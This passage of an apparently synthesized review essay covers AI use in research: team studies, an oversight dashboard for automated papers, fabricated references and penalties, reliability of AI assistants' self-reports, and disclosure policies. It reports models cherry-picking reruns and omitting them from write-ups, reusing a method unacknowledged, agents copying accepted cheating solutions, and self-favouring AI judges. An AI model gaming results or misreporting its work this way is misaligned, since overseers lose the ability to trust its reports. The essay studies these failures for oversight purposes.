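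The observers logged 33 interactions. The teams accepted one output and modified five, and nobody recorded a decision on the other 27. Some people may have decided privately, and a busy observer may have missed some decisions, so the teams may not have used all 27 blindly. But teammates can't question a private decision, and participants in all three teams reported trouble keeping up. One wrote that there was "no time to consume AI generated results and make knowledgeable decisions on it". Two teams admitted that they had pressed ahead instead of vetting the work.

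About half an hour in, one team decided to design its experiment without AI. Sankaran and Banerjee interpret this as protecting the stage where a mistake would be hardest to undo. Afterwards, the teams wanted to work through the stages in order instead of splitting up, and some wanted a way to share their AI sessions with each other, but no team asked for a stronger model.

This was a very small study, with one session, participants from one organisation and no teams working without AI. Any group that has to write a paper in 100 minutes will cut corners, so the study can't show how much of the trouble came from AI and how much from the time limit. Nobody graded the papers. An automated system produced a complete draft on the same problem without human help, but we don't know whether it was better or worse than the teams' papers.

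Sankaran and Banerjee conclude that AI tools should connect teammates' work and support decisions that the whole team can see. This is plausible, but using AI together does not always help. They cite a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap, in which pairs talked a problem through and then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript. Those documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale, though differences in session times and dropout make the cause uncertain. An easier first step would be to require a name and a decision beside every AI output that enters a shared draft.

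### A tool for overseeing many papers at once

Software can help people choose what to read when nobody can read everything. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, present such a tool and try it on papers from FARS, an automated research system. FARS started in February 2026 and produced more than 166 papers in 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours. Pal and Mueller analysed the first 103.

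AIMC places each paper on a map, with papers on similar subjects close together. Each point's colour shows the paper's review score, and its size shows how much the paper differs from the rest of the collection. Other charts show which weaknesses occur together, how they change over time and which subjects score best. A supervisor might notice, for example, that papers in one cluster often contain weak comparisons with existing methods, and correct the system's instructions once instead of criticising each paper separately.

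About 76% of the papers scored between 5.0 and 6.0, which Pal and Mueller label acceptable, and very few scored higher. Papers that scored below 5.0 more often had weak comparisons, missing related work and too little statistical testing. Pal and Mueller suggest that rigour distinguishes the better papers more than novelty does. However, the scores and the weaknesses came from the same reviews, so the pattern may show only what the reviewer gives weight to.

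That reviewer was also an AI service, PaperReview.ai. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review, and that AIMC doesn't validate any scientific claim. The tool directs attention well only where the automated reviews are sound. If the reviewer misses a fabricated result in a polished paper, AIMC will show the paper as good, and a supervisor who follows the map will spend her time elsewhere.

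Anyone using such a tool should therefore also read some papers chosen at random, including ones with high scores. This is the only way to estimate how many serious errors the automated reviews miss, and a fairly small sample can be enough. If experts thoroughly checked 60 randomly chosen manuscripts from OpenAI's 722 and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 722 had one, provided that they would have noticed any serious error in the papers they checked.

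## Fabricated references in papers signed by human authors

A fabricated reference is a citation of a work that does not exist. A language model can easily produce one by generating a believable author, title and journal. Checking a reference takes far less skill than checking a proof, since anyone can search for the title in a minute or two. Authors also accept responsibility for everything in the papers they publish. Fabricated references are therefore one of the few errors that show how well final sign-off works in ordinary research.

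### Counts from conferences and journals

The best-known count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) reports at least 100 confirmed fabricated references at one of the main machine-learning conferences. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that they appeared in 51 papers, each of which had at least three reviewers. GPTZero also scanned papers under review for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, 300 of them according to AI Productivity. Unless GPTZero chose those papers at random, we can infer little from them about the whole conference.

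GPTZero profits from alarm about fabricated references, so counts by others matter more. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched two years of papers from three computational linguistics conferences. The chairs of ACL, one of those conferences, checked the papers accepted for 2026, and experts confirmed every case. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education, including the SIGCSE TS conference.

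| Papers checked | Fabricated references |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025: 4,841 of 5,290 accepted papers | At least 100, in 51 papers (about 1%) |
| ICLR 2026: 300 papers under review | More than 50 |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024–2025: all papers | In nearly 300 papers, half of them at EMNLP 2025 |
| ACL 2026: accepted papers | In more than 100 papers |
| SIGCSE TS 2026: all papers | 17, in 7 papers (up from 3 references in 2025) |

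The ACL 2026 figure is probably the most trustworthy, because the chairs had no wish to throw out papers they had already accepted.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

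*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. It estimates that these four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. By August of that year, 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv were fabricated, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law.

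The two studies' counts of fabricated references in PubMed Central differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, while the Lancet audit found 4,046 in total, according to Aaron Tay of Singapore Management University's library. Tay notes that the audit, by Topaz's team, tried to verify only references with a PubMed identifier, so it would have missed any fabricated reference without one. Its figure is therefore too low for the whole archive. Zhao and colleagues attribute the entire rise in untraceable references to AI, so their figure is too high if anything else contributed. But they also count only references with a non-existent title, and they consider their estimate a lower bound.

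### How investigators identify a fabricated reference

Zhao and colleagues searched two large indexes of research papers for the title of each reference and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove items such as news articles and to repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some genuine references still go unmatched because of typing errors or obscure journals, so Zhao and colleagues measured how far the unmatched rate had risen above its level before ChatGPT, rather than counting every unmatched reference as fabricated.

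This method can estimate a total, but it can't establish that a particular author is at fault. An investigator who wants to name individual papers has to deal with many false alarms, even with a good tool, because fabricated references are so rare. Suppose that 3 references in 1,000 are fabricated, and a tool catches all three but also flags 2% of the genuine ones. It will flag about 23 references, of which about 20 are genuine.

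Similarly, the computing education study's search produced 464 candidates, but only 30 (6%) counted as fabricated after a deliberately cautious manual check. The Lancet audit did better, with 91% of its flags correct, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of all genuine references as fabricated, while CiteAudit, a free tool built for the purpose, was 97.2% accurate. GPTZero's count of 100 confirmed cases doesn't show how many genuine references its tool also flagged.

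### Missing papers, wrong details and unsupported claims

A reference can be wrong in three ways, and people often use "hallucinated" for more than one of them.

Some fabricated references cite papers that do not exist. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, according to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). Software can find most of these references by searching for the cited title.

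**The paper exists but its details are wrong.** Nature (2026) describes a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint researcher Guillaume Cabanac posted in 2021. The citation listed *Nature* as the journal, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. Software can find this fault too, but it may be hard to tell a garbled reference from an invented one. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of GPTZero's 100 NeurIPS cases as complete inventions and 27 as having partly corrupted details.

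**Some cited papers exist but do not support the claim.** Somebody has to read the cited paper to detect this. Zhao and colleagues consider the problem more common than fabrication and harder to detect, though they don't count it. Hosseini, a researcher who commented on the Lancet audit for Retraction Watch, called inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations the "bigger and more important problem".

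*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examines 36 academic documents written by four AI systems. Prompts that strictly required citations were associated with more invalid references, while prompts without this requirement more often produced unsupported claims. An author who deletes every untraceable reference but keeps the sentences that relied on them will pass an automated check of the references, even though those sentences now lack support.

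### How they get past authors, co-authors and reviewers

Some authors never check the finished reference list. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. The commentary's two authors had given Microsoft Copilot the PubMed identifiers of their sources and asked it to format them as references. Most of the dozen or so references it returned could not be found in public databases, and neither author had checked them. Since they had asked Copilot only to format the references, they may well have read the real papers.

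Such shortcuts seem to be common. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they paste formatted references into their papers without checking them.

Even a careful author can miss a fabricated reference. Topaz began his audit after a chatbot added one to his commentary while polishing it. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he knew the risk and had checked his citations, but a journal editor had to catch this one. An author who checks the references and then asks an AI for one more edit needs to check them again.

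Having more co-authors may help prevent fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found much lower rates in papers by larger teams, and last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers. Larger teams differ from small ones in many ways, though, so the lower rates may not be due to extra readers.

Reviewers concentrate on a paper's argument and can miss fabricated references, which often name real specialists and have plausible titles and dates. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 preprints that contained untraceable references through to publication. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions, despite authors' revisions, peer review and editing.

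A quick search can also mislead, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. A fabricated paper can therefore seem to exist once somebody has cited it. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* traces one such reference to articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Opening the cited paper is a safer check than finding its title in a search.

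The rate of untraceable references was stable until late 2022 and then climbed, so on this measure people using AI do worse than people did alone. They still do far better than AI alone. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, between 19.9% and 91.4% of model-generated references were fabricated. Nobody can calculate what share of false references authors catch, because nobody knows how many they deleted before submitting.

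### Penalties in late 2026

In May 2026 arXiv announced what The Next Web calls the first formal penalty by a major preprint platform for careless AI use. CERN Courier (2026) describes how it works. An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. All co-authors who consented to a paper usually share responsibility. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, however, arXiv leaves the collaboration to identify and punish the person who posted it, though arXiv may also suspend that person.

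ICLR treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics. ACL applies its rule whether a person or an AI invented the reference.

| Organisation | What triggers the penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | "Incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output | One-year suspension. Some authors must then submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before the restriction ends |
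| ICLR 2026 | Hallucinated references | Rejection without review |
| ACL 2026 | References that experts confirm do not exist | Rejection, even after acceptance. Authors may resubmit in the normal way |

NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations. Journals can retract a paper, as PNAS did, but they rarely act. When Topaz's team did its audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

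There is little evidence yet that the penalties work. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and the Lancet audit in early 2026, both before arXiv's announcement. Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). arXiv's workload is also growing despite a cap on submissions per author, and it received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

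On 28 November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". If so, better tools may have helped more than penalties, since assistants that search for real papers largely avoid inventing them. But in September, the test of 26 models on biomedical references still found the models unreliable.

Checking references before publication looks more promising than punishing authors afterwards. 李 and 梅 report that the *Science* journals run automated checks on references, and that a spokesperson said they had found no fabricated ones in any paper they had published, though weak checks could have missed some. ICLR has hired GPTZero to screen future submissions, the company's chief executive told Fortune (2026). Approval gates may also help, as made-up references and facts were much rarer in HLER's gated runs.

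### Is an unchecked reference misconduct?

The publisher Frontiers argued in June 2026 that the research community should stop treating every AI-related problem as misconduct. *AI in research* (2026) points out that AI use is now normal but the limits of acceptable use remain unclear. A discussion held by COPE, which advises journals on publication ethics, produced similar advice. Editors should ask authors neutrally about suspected AI use and act in proportion to the evidence, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025).

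The NeurIPS board suggested that authors may have innocently given a model a partial description of a source and asked it for a formatted reference. Something very similar happened in the PNAS case. Errors can also have nothing to do with AI. In September 2026, Sweden's national misconduct committee dismissed a case against a professor over allegedly hallucinated references in her book. She denied that they were fabricated and spoke of "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

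The opposing view is that the cause hardly matters, because checking the references was the author's job. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) argues that inserting unverified references to works that don't exist is indistinguishable from falsification, a recognised form of misconduct. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that when there are clear signs of unchecked AI output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in ChatAI, 2026).

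Dietterich's conclusion is too strong for a single false reference. One false reference proves that nobody opened that source in the final version, but the authors may have read everything else carefully, as Topaz's experience suggests. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the increase came mostly from papers in which a small share of the references was untraceable. But when 18 of 30 references are false, it is hard to believe that anyone read the list.

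A fabricated reference does far more damage when it supplies data to a meta-analysis than when it appears in an introduction. Hosseini objects that the Lancet audit did not separate minor references from those that effectively serve as data.

A fair rule could penalise carelessness without calling it fraud. ACL's approach comes close, because authors lose their place at the conference but can resubmit a corrected paper. A year's suspension from arXiv seems harsh for a doctoral student with one bad reference in a bibliography that a co-author formatted, though it would suit an author who repeatedly submits bad references.

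### False references and errors in code or statistics

Authors who skip a one-minute check of a reference may also skip checks that take a day. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references found in accepted ones, even though the moderators did not systematically check reference lists. This offers some support for the idea, since it suggests that fabricated references tend to occur alongside other weaknesses.

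But authors may also neglect the bibliography because they are busy with the statistics, which they consider more important. Code is also harder to check than references, even for people who try. Faulty code can run normally, as it did in the AI replication games, and there is no index where people can look up the right version.

Even if false references were a strong sign of serious errors, checking for them would identify few of the papers with such errors. Suppose that 10 papers in 1,000 contain a false reference and that half of those 10 have a serious coding error, compared with 10% of the other 990. Then 104 papers have a serious coding error, and only five of them contain a false reference.

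A clean bibliography will also become weaker evidence of care as automatic checkers spread, because an author can run one without reading any of the cited papers. To measure how strongly false references indicate carelessness now, researchers could match each paper that contains them with a similar one that doesn't, and have people examine the code of both without knowing which is which.

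## What AI assistants report about their own research work

A person who reviews an assistant's work usually starts with the assistant's own summary. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found good reasons not to trust such summaries when it tried to hand its own work to AI models. Checking a reference takes a minute or two, but checking a summary can mean redoing the analysis, so it's tempting to trust the summary.

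### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how six models did on tasks drawn from real work at Epoch. People graded the output against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

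An October round of the trial had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. The top models at that point, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month.

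In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score work by the share of grading criteria it meets, though some criteria are much easier than others. They count a task with a 65% score as failed, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was asked to test other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do.

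This can do a lot of damage. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and is cut off on the other 22. Its accuracy is 70% if the cut-off runs count as failures, but about 90% on the questions it finished. A reviewer who recalculated the 70% would find no mistake.

On the research tasks in the November trial, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Readers of the finished report can easily miss these problems, because recognizing a reused idea takes knowledge of the literature, and the report may not show that the model tried only once. Simple errors are also becoming a less reliable guide to quality. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's uneven performance is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes it harder to describe.

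Epoch's findings don't show that models are worse than people at all research judgement. Hall, whose vote-by-mail experiment now "feels almost trivial" to him, has since tested newer models against the published work of his doctoral adviser, a leading political scientist. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. At Epoch, by contrast, designing informative experiments was one of the models' weak points. The two tests used different tasks and standards, so a department would have to try a model on its own kind of work.

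The trial compared AI working alone with the standard for employees, and did not measure what employees produce with AI help. A draft that meets 82% of the criteria could save or waste a researcher's time, depending on how long it takes to find the criteria it misses. Epoch already partly automates one basic charting task, which it removed from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try.

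### Reruns, borrowed ideas and shortcuts

Another Epoch experiment compared what models did with what they wrote about it. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on AI chips and asked them for a new way to train language models. They compared the results with SDPO, a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no gain.

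Both models reported better results than these. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. In its final write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its write-up.

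Reporting only the best of several runs inflates the result, and the noisier the scores, the greater the inflation. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is no better. Readers can allow for this if the report says that the figure is the best of ten.

Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. SDPO was probably in the training data of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. That model got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, and it searched the code it had been given for "SDPO", but its account did not mention SDPO. Owen and Bye say it is unclear whether the inflated results came from intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The cause makes little difference to a reviewer, since somebody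 has to check every result either way. This was a single task, so it can't show how often such omissions occur in research generally.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they hope to hear, may explain why Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis much more often when asked to, and why agents attempting impossible reproductions sometimes returned the published number. Leaving the expected answer out of the request should reduce this risk, as withholding the paper did in the reproduction tests.

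Agents may also copy shortcuts from each other. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) reports on 17 preregistered experiments by Sumer Vaid with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. After seeing an accepted cheating solution, 94% of coding agents copied one. The behaviour continued on new problems and after rejection. The 94% figure comes from coding tasks in which agents could see a successful cheat, so it is not an estimate of how often research agents cheat. But agents in a large automated project often see each other's work, so one accepted shortcut could spread before anyone reads the summaries.

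The project's main measure of progress may not reveal the problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an automated run in which several agents worked on training a model to fill in missing information. The human researcher first reported that all the agents had stayed focused and submitted valuable work, and the score had risen steadily. But check-ins on individual agents found that one had stopped its own run to copy a competitor. Copying a better method may be sensible, but a researcher who didn't know about it could mistake the two agents' similar results for independent confirmation.

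### Stated confidence on CORE-Bench

A laboratory could concentrate its checking on an AI assistant's doubtful results if the assistant's confidence ratings reliably identified them. Nadgir and colleagues tested this on the corrected version of CORE-Bench, which measures whether agents can rerun a paper's code. They ran five agents, all using OpenAI models, through five extra trials each and asked for a confidence rating after every run. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%.

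The agents' confidence estimates were very poorly calibrated and too pessimistic. A laboratory could correct for this by adding about 61 points to each estimate, but that would not help it choose what to check, because the estimates were no better than random guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 results, of which 70 are wrong, and time to review 200. If stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the 200 results with the lowest confidence should include 14 wrong ones, the same as a random 200. A perfect reviewer would catch all 14 but leave 56 wrong results among the other 800, which is still a 7% error rate. A reviewer with the 60% catch rate from the earlier example would catch about 8 and leave 62. If confidence were informative enough that half the wrong results fell in the lowest fifth, the same 200 would include 35 of them.

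The laboratory would also probably wrongly assume that the other 800 are safe. Checking a random 200 would find no more errors on average, but it would give a fair estimate of the error rate in the whole batch.

Reviewing every run below a fixed level of confidence would not work either. Stated confidence averaged 32.1%, so it can have been 90% or higher in at most 36% of the runs. If a person reviewed every run below 90%, they would have to review at least 64% of the runs, and nearly all of those would be correct.

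The agents reported lower confidence when more of their commands failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. An agent might find a software package missing, install it, get the right answer and still report low confidence. Many failures on the task itself involve no such trouble. Nadgir and colleagues traced the causes of 56 failures in a separate set of runs with several agent programs. The most common cause, with 18 cases, was computing or choosing the wrong quantity. In one case, GPT-5.4 calculated all four scores in a drug-sensitivity study and then reported the wrong one.

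An agent's actions are a better guide to whether it succeeded than its stated confidence. Agents succeeded in 95.2% of the 269 cases where they found and fixed the cause of a problem in the original code, but in 67.8% of the 59 cases where they abandoned that code and rewrote it. These figures imply 13 failures after fixes and 19 after rewrites, so a reviewer who looked only at the rewrites would read 18% of the cases, which include 59% of the failures. Some of the gap may reflect differences between programs, since the weakest one rewrote code more often, but the pattern was similar on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

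### Using one AI to check another

In the November trial, models also preferred their own output to better human work. An assistant may therefore discard the better of two drafts, or replace good passages with worse ones when it edits a colleague's text. If a laboratory asks an AI to judge whether its AI drafts are as good as its staff's, the answer will tend to be too favourable to the AI drafts.

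A reader's comment under the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests a simple explanation for part of this bias. On this account, a model has to work out what it would have answered itself in order to judge an answer. Two copies of one model will often make the same mistake because they have the same gaps in knowledge, so the second copy marks the first one's wrong answer as correct even if it has no preference for its own work.

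Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. A second, equally accurate AI answers the same questions, and the laboratory accepts an answer only when the two agree.

| Second AI | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that repeats 6 of the 10 mistakes | 92 | 6 (6.5%) |
| A model whose mistakes are unrelated | At most 82 | At most 1 (1.2%) |

Both checks improve on the assistant alone, which was wrong 10% of the time. Checking with the unrelated model is much safer, but it leaves more disagreements for people to resolve. In practice, models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are partly related. The real benefit will therefore be between the two rows.

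When a conversation presents an action as a model's own, the model tends to rate it as safer and more correct, and it approves more insecure code. Tests that use only work by people or other models can miss this bias. It is better to check the work in a fresh session, remove any sign of who did it, and ask for specific faults instead of a verdict. Replacing words with synonyms can also make it harder for a model to recognise and favour its own answers.

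The quality of a check also depends on what the checker can see. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) ran agent-written papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the system behind the PaperReview.ai service that graded the FARS papers. It concludes that this reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". Review with access to the files behind each paper revealed recurring failures. Similarly, in the SDPO experiment, a second AI given only Sol's write-up would have found no mention of the reruns, however good it was at reviewing.

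### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both cover honest reporting. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. If Claude can't see a way to do a task as specified, it should say so rather than bypass a standard or safeguard. Under the constitution, Claude should also take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight because it works so fast.

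The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to mislead users, either by stating something false or by deliberately withholding information. They warn against sycophancy and ask models to express uncertainty when it matters to the user. They rank no answer above a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer below both.

These are good rules, but the two write-ups in the SDPO experiment fell short of them. Neither described the reruns fairly, and a reader would have misjudged how well the methods worked. The documents describe what developers are aiming for, so a reviewer can't use them to estimate how often a model complies. An instruction to express uncertainty is also hard to make useful, because an agent can follow it by stating 32% confidence in nearly everything, which doesn't help the reader decide what to check.

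Developers can change some behaviour quickly. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says users can delegate with greater confidence in the model's judgement. On hard or impossible tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra is much better at staying within limits, but this result doesn't measure whether it describes its work fairly. Astra is also the model that used SDPO without naming it and mistook its own faulty set-up for a finding. A reviewer would learn more from a published rate of omissions, found by comparing models' reports with records of what they did.

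### Reports that are easy to check

A report makes review easier when it points the reader to something she can check with much less effort than redoing the work. A report can be clearly written and modest in tone and still be wrong.

| Makes human review easier | Only makes the work look more reliable |
|---|---|
| Giving the number of runs and all their scores | Giving the best score to two decimal places |
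| Naming the earlier method that the work builds on | Explaining the mechanism at length |
| Listing the steps that failed or that the agent skipped | Adding a general paragraph on limitations |
| Linking each number to the file and line that produced it | Stating that all results have been verified |
| Marking where the agent rewrote the original code | Attaching an untested confidence percentage |

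Even the behaviours on the left can mislead if the report is incomplete. An agent could list four failed steps and omit a fifth, and the list would still make the report seem candid. A link to a line of code is safer because the reviewer can see at once whether that line produces the reported number.

A reviewer can also ask the assistant which three decisions would change the result most, and start checking there. This is more useful than asking "Did you check this?", which encourages the assistant to say yes. For the vote-by-mail paper, the answer might have included how the code defined universal mail voting. But an assistant could also leave the most important decision off its list.

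A laboratory can test how far to trust its assistant's reports by picking 20 finished tasks at random, comparing each summary with a log kept independently of the assistant, and counting the summaries that omit something a reader would need to know. If none do, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the assistant omits such things less than about 14% of the time on similar tasks. It should repeat the test when the model changes, since Epoch's best score changed by 17 points between October and November.

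## Recording who decided and who did the work

A laboratory can compare its assistant's summaries with a log, but readers of the published paper usually see only the disclosure, often a sentence or two on how the authors used AI. In an Oxford University Press (OUP) survey of more than 2,600 researchers worldwide, 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose, according to Heaton's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026).

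Only 36% of respondents said they record their AI use during a project. The rest have to write the disclosure from memory, perhaps a year after an assistant cleaned the data. More respondents, 80%, said they always cross-check AI output. If both figures cover the same people, at least 44% check AI output but don't record their AI use, so they would find it hard to show others what they checked.

### What publishers ask authors to disclose

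OUP's revised rules, published with the survey on 10 September 2026, require authors to disclose any significant use of AI, verify what it generates, and take care with unpublished, copyrighted or sensitive material. Springer Nature published its own framework the same day (Research Information, *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors*, 2026).

Springer Nature sorts uses of AI by risk. The *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) give examples at each level:

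- **Green (permitted).** Polishing language, cleaning data, comparing methodological options.
- **Amber (permitted with oversight, verification and disclosure).** Recommending statistical tests, looking for patterns in data, extensive copy editing.
- **Red (not permitted).** Fabricating results, handing peer review to a language model, or presenting AI-generated hypotheses, analyses or conclusions as human.

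The levels are broadly sensible, but some of the examples are hard to tell apart. An author who asks which of three models suits her data is both comparing methodological options (green) and getting a recommendation (amber). Data cleaning is also an odd choice for the lowest level. Claude's data errors changed the estimate in the vote-by-mail paper, and the code that prepares a dataset often includes decisions about what a variable means.

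In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*. It sets a simpler general rule, which also applies to reviewers and editors.

| | What to disclose | Details requested |
|---|---|---|
| OUP | Any significant use | How the tools contributed to the work |
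| Springer Nature | Any use, including AI-assisted copy editing | Tool versions, dates, prompts and the extent of AI's contribution |
| ICMJE | Use at any stage of preparing, editing or reviewing a manuscript | Which tool and for what purpose |

OUP's rule leaves authors to decide what "significant" means, which is roughly what the 74% were unsure about. Springer Nature's *AI GUIDANCE FOR RESEARCHERS, EDITORS AND REVIEWERS* avoids this problem by asking authors to declare any use. It tells them to describe AI used in the research in their methods section and to add an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper. It also reverses an earlier rule, found in a 2025 copy of Springer's policy *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that authors did not need to declare AI-assisted copy editing.

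A reader can't tell from the details in the table whether anyone checked the output. According to *Oxford University Press AI Guidelines*, a summary by Enago, a company that sells editing services, OUP's April 2026 rules did better on this point by requiring authors to explain why they had used a tool and how they had validated its output. Grammar and spelling checks were exempt.

Journals also differ on where authors should put this information. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* examined 32 journals in orthopaedics and general medicine. Of the 29 with a policy, 28 required disclosure. Eleven asked for it in the methods section and four in a separate section. Others asked for it in the cover letter or in several places, or did not specify. The International Science Council and others are working on a global reporting standard, which could at least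 settle where the statement goes.

### Why so few papers disclose AI use

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compared what authors disclosed with how much AI text their papers seemed to contain. About 70% of the 5,114 journals studied had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. But a full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found only 76, or about 0.1%, that disclosed AI help with writing.

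By the first quarter of 2025 the disclosure rate had reached 0.43%, up from 0.01% two years before, but the estimated share of AI content was still about 40 times as large. He and Bu conclude that only one paper discloses AI use for every 40 that show statistical signs of it.

This ratio probably exaggerates how many authors broke the rules. The detection method estimates how much AI text a large group of papers contains, and it can't distinguish polishing from drafting. Some journals didn't require authors to declare polishing. He and Bu also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, although some journals asked for them just before the references or in the cover letter. But even if nine out of ten authors who didn't disclose had a good reason, about four papers would still wrongly lack a disclosure for each one that had it.

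The policies seem to have made little difference. AI content grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and those journals published two-thirds of the papers with disclosures, which is roughly the share expected if policies had no effect. This is weak evidence, because there were only 76 papers and the journals varied greatly in size. Many of the policies may also have been too new to show an effect.

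Authors have several reasons to stay silent:

- **They expect a penalty.** In OUP's survey, 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) emphasises the same explanation for He and Bu's result, and the European Commission has cited evidence that assessors may mark disclosed work down.
- **They don't know what counts.** One respondent told OUP that they make their AI use "undetectable" because they aren't sure what to disclose.
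- **Nobody asks.** Of 1,119 respondents who had published an article in the past year, 42% said the journal had asked whether they used AI and 40% said it hadn't, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). Among 535 who answered about grant applications, 61% said that nobody had asked.

An author who discloses AI use therefore risks a worse review now, while one who stays silent runs a small but potentially serious risk later. A journal policy quoted in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading* allows the journal to request an author's prompts and outputs, and to reject or retract a paper if the author can't supply the output. But this does little to deter authors when detection can't reliably identify individual papers.

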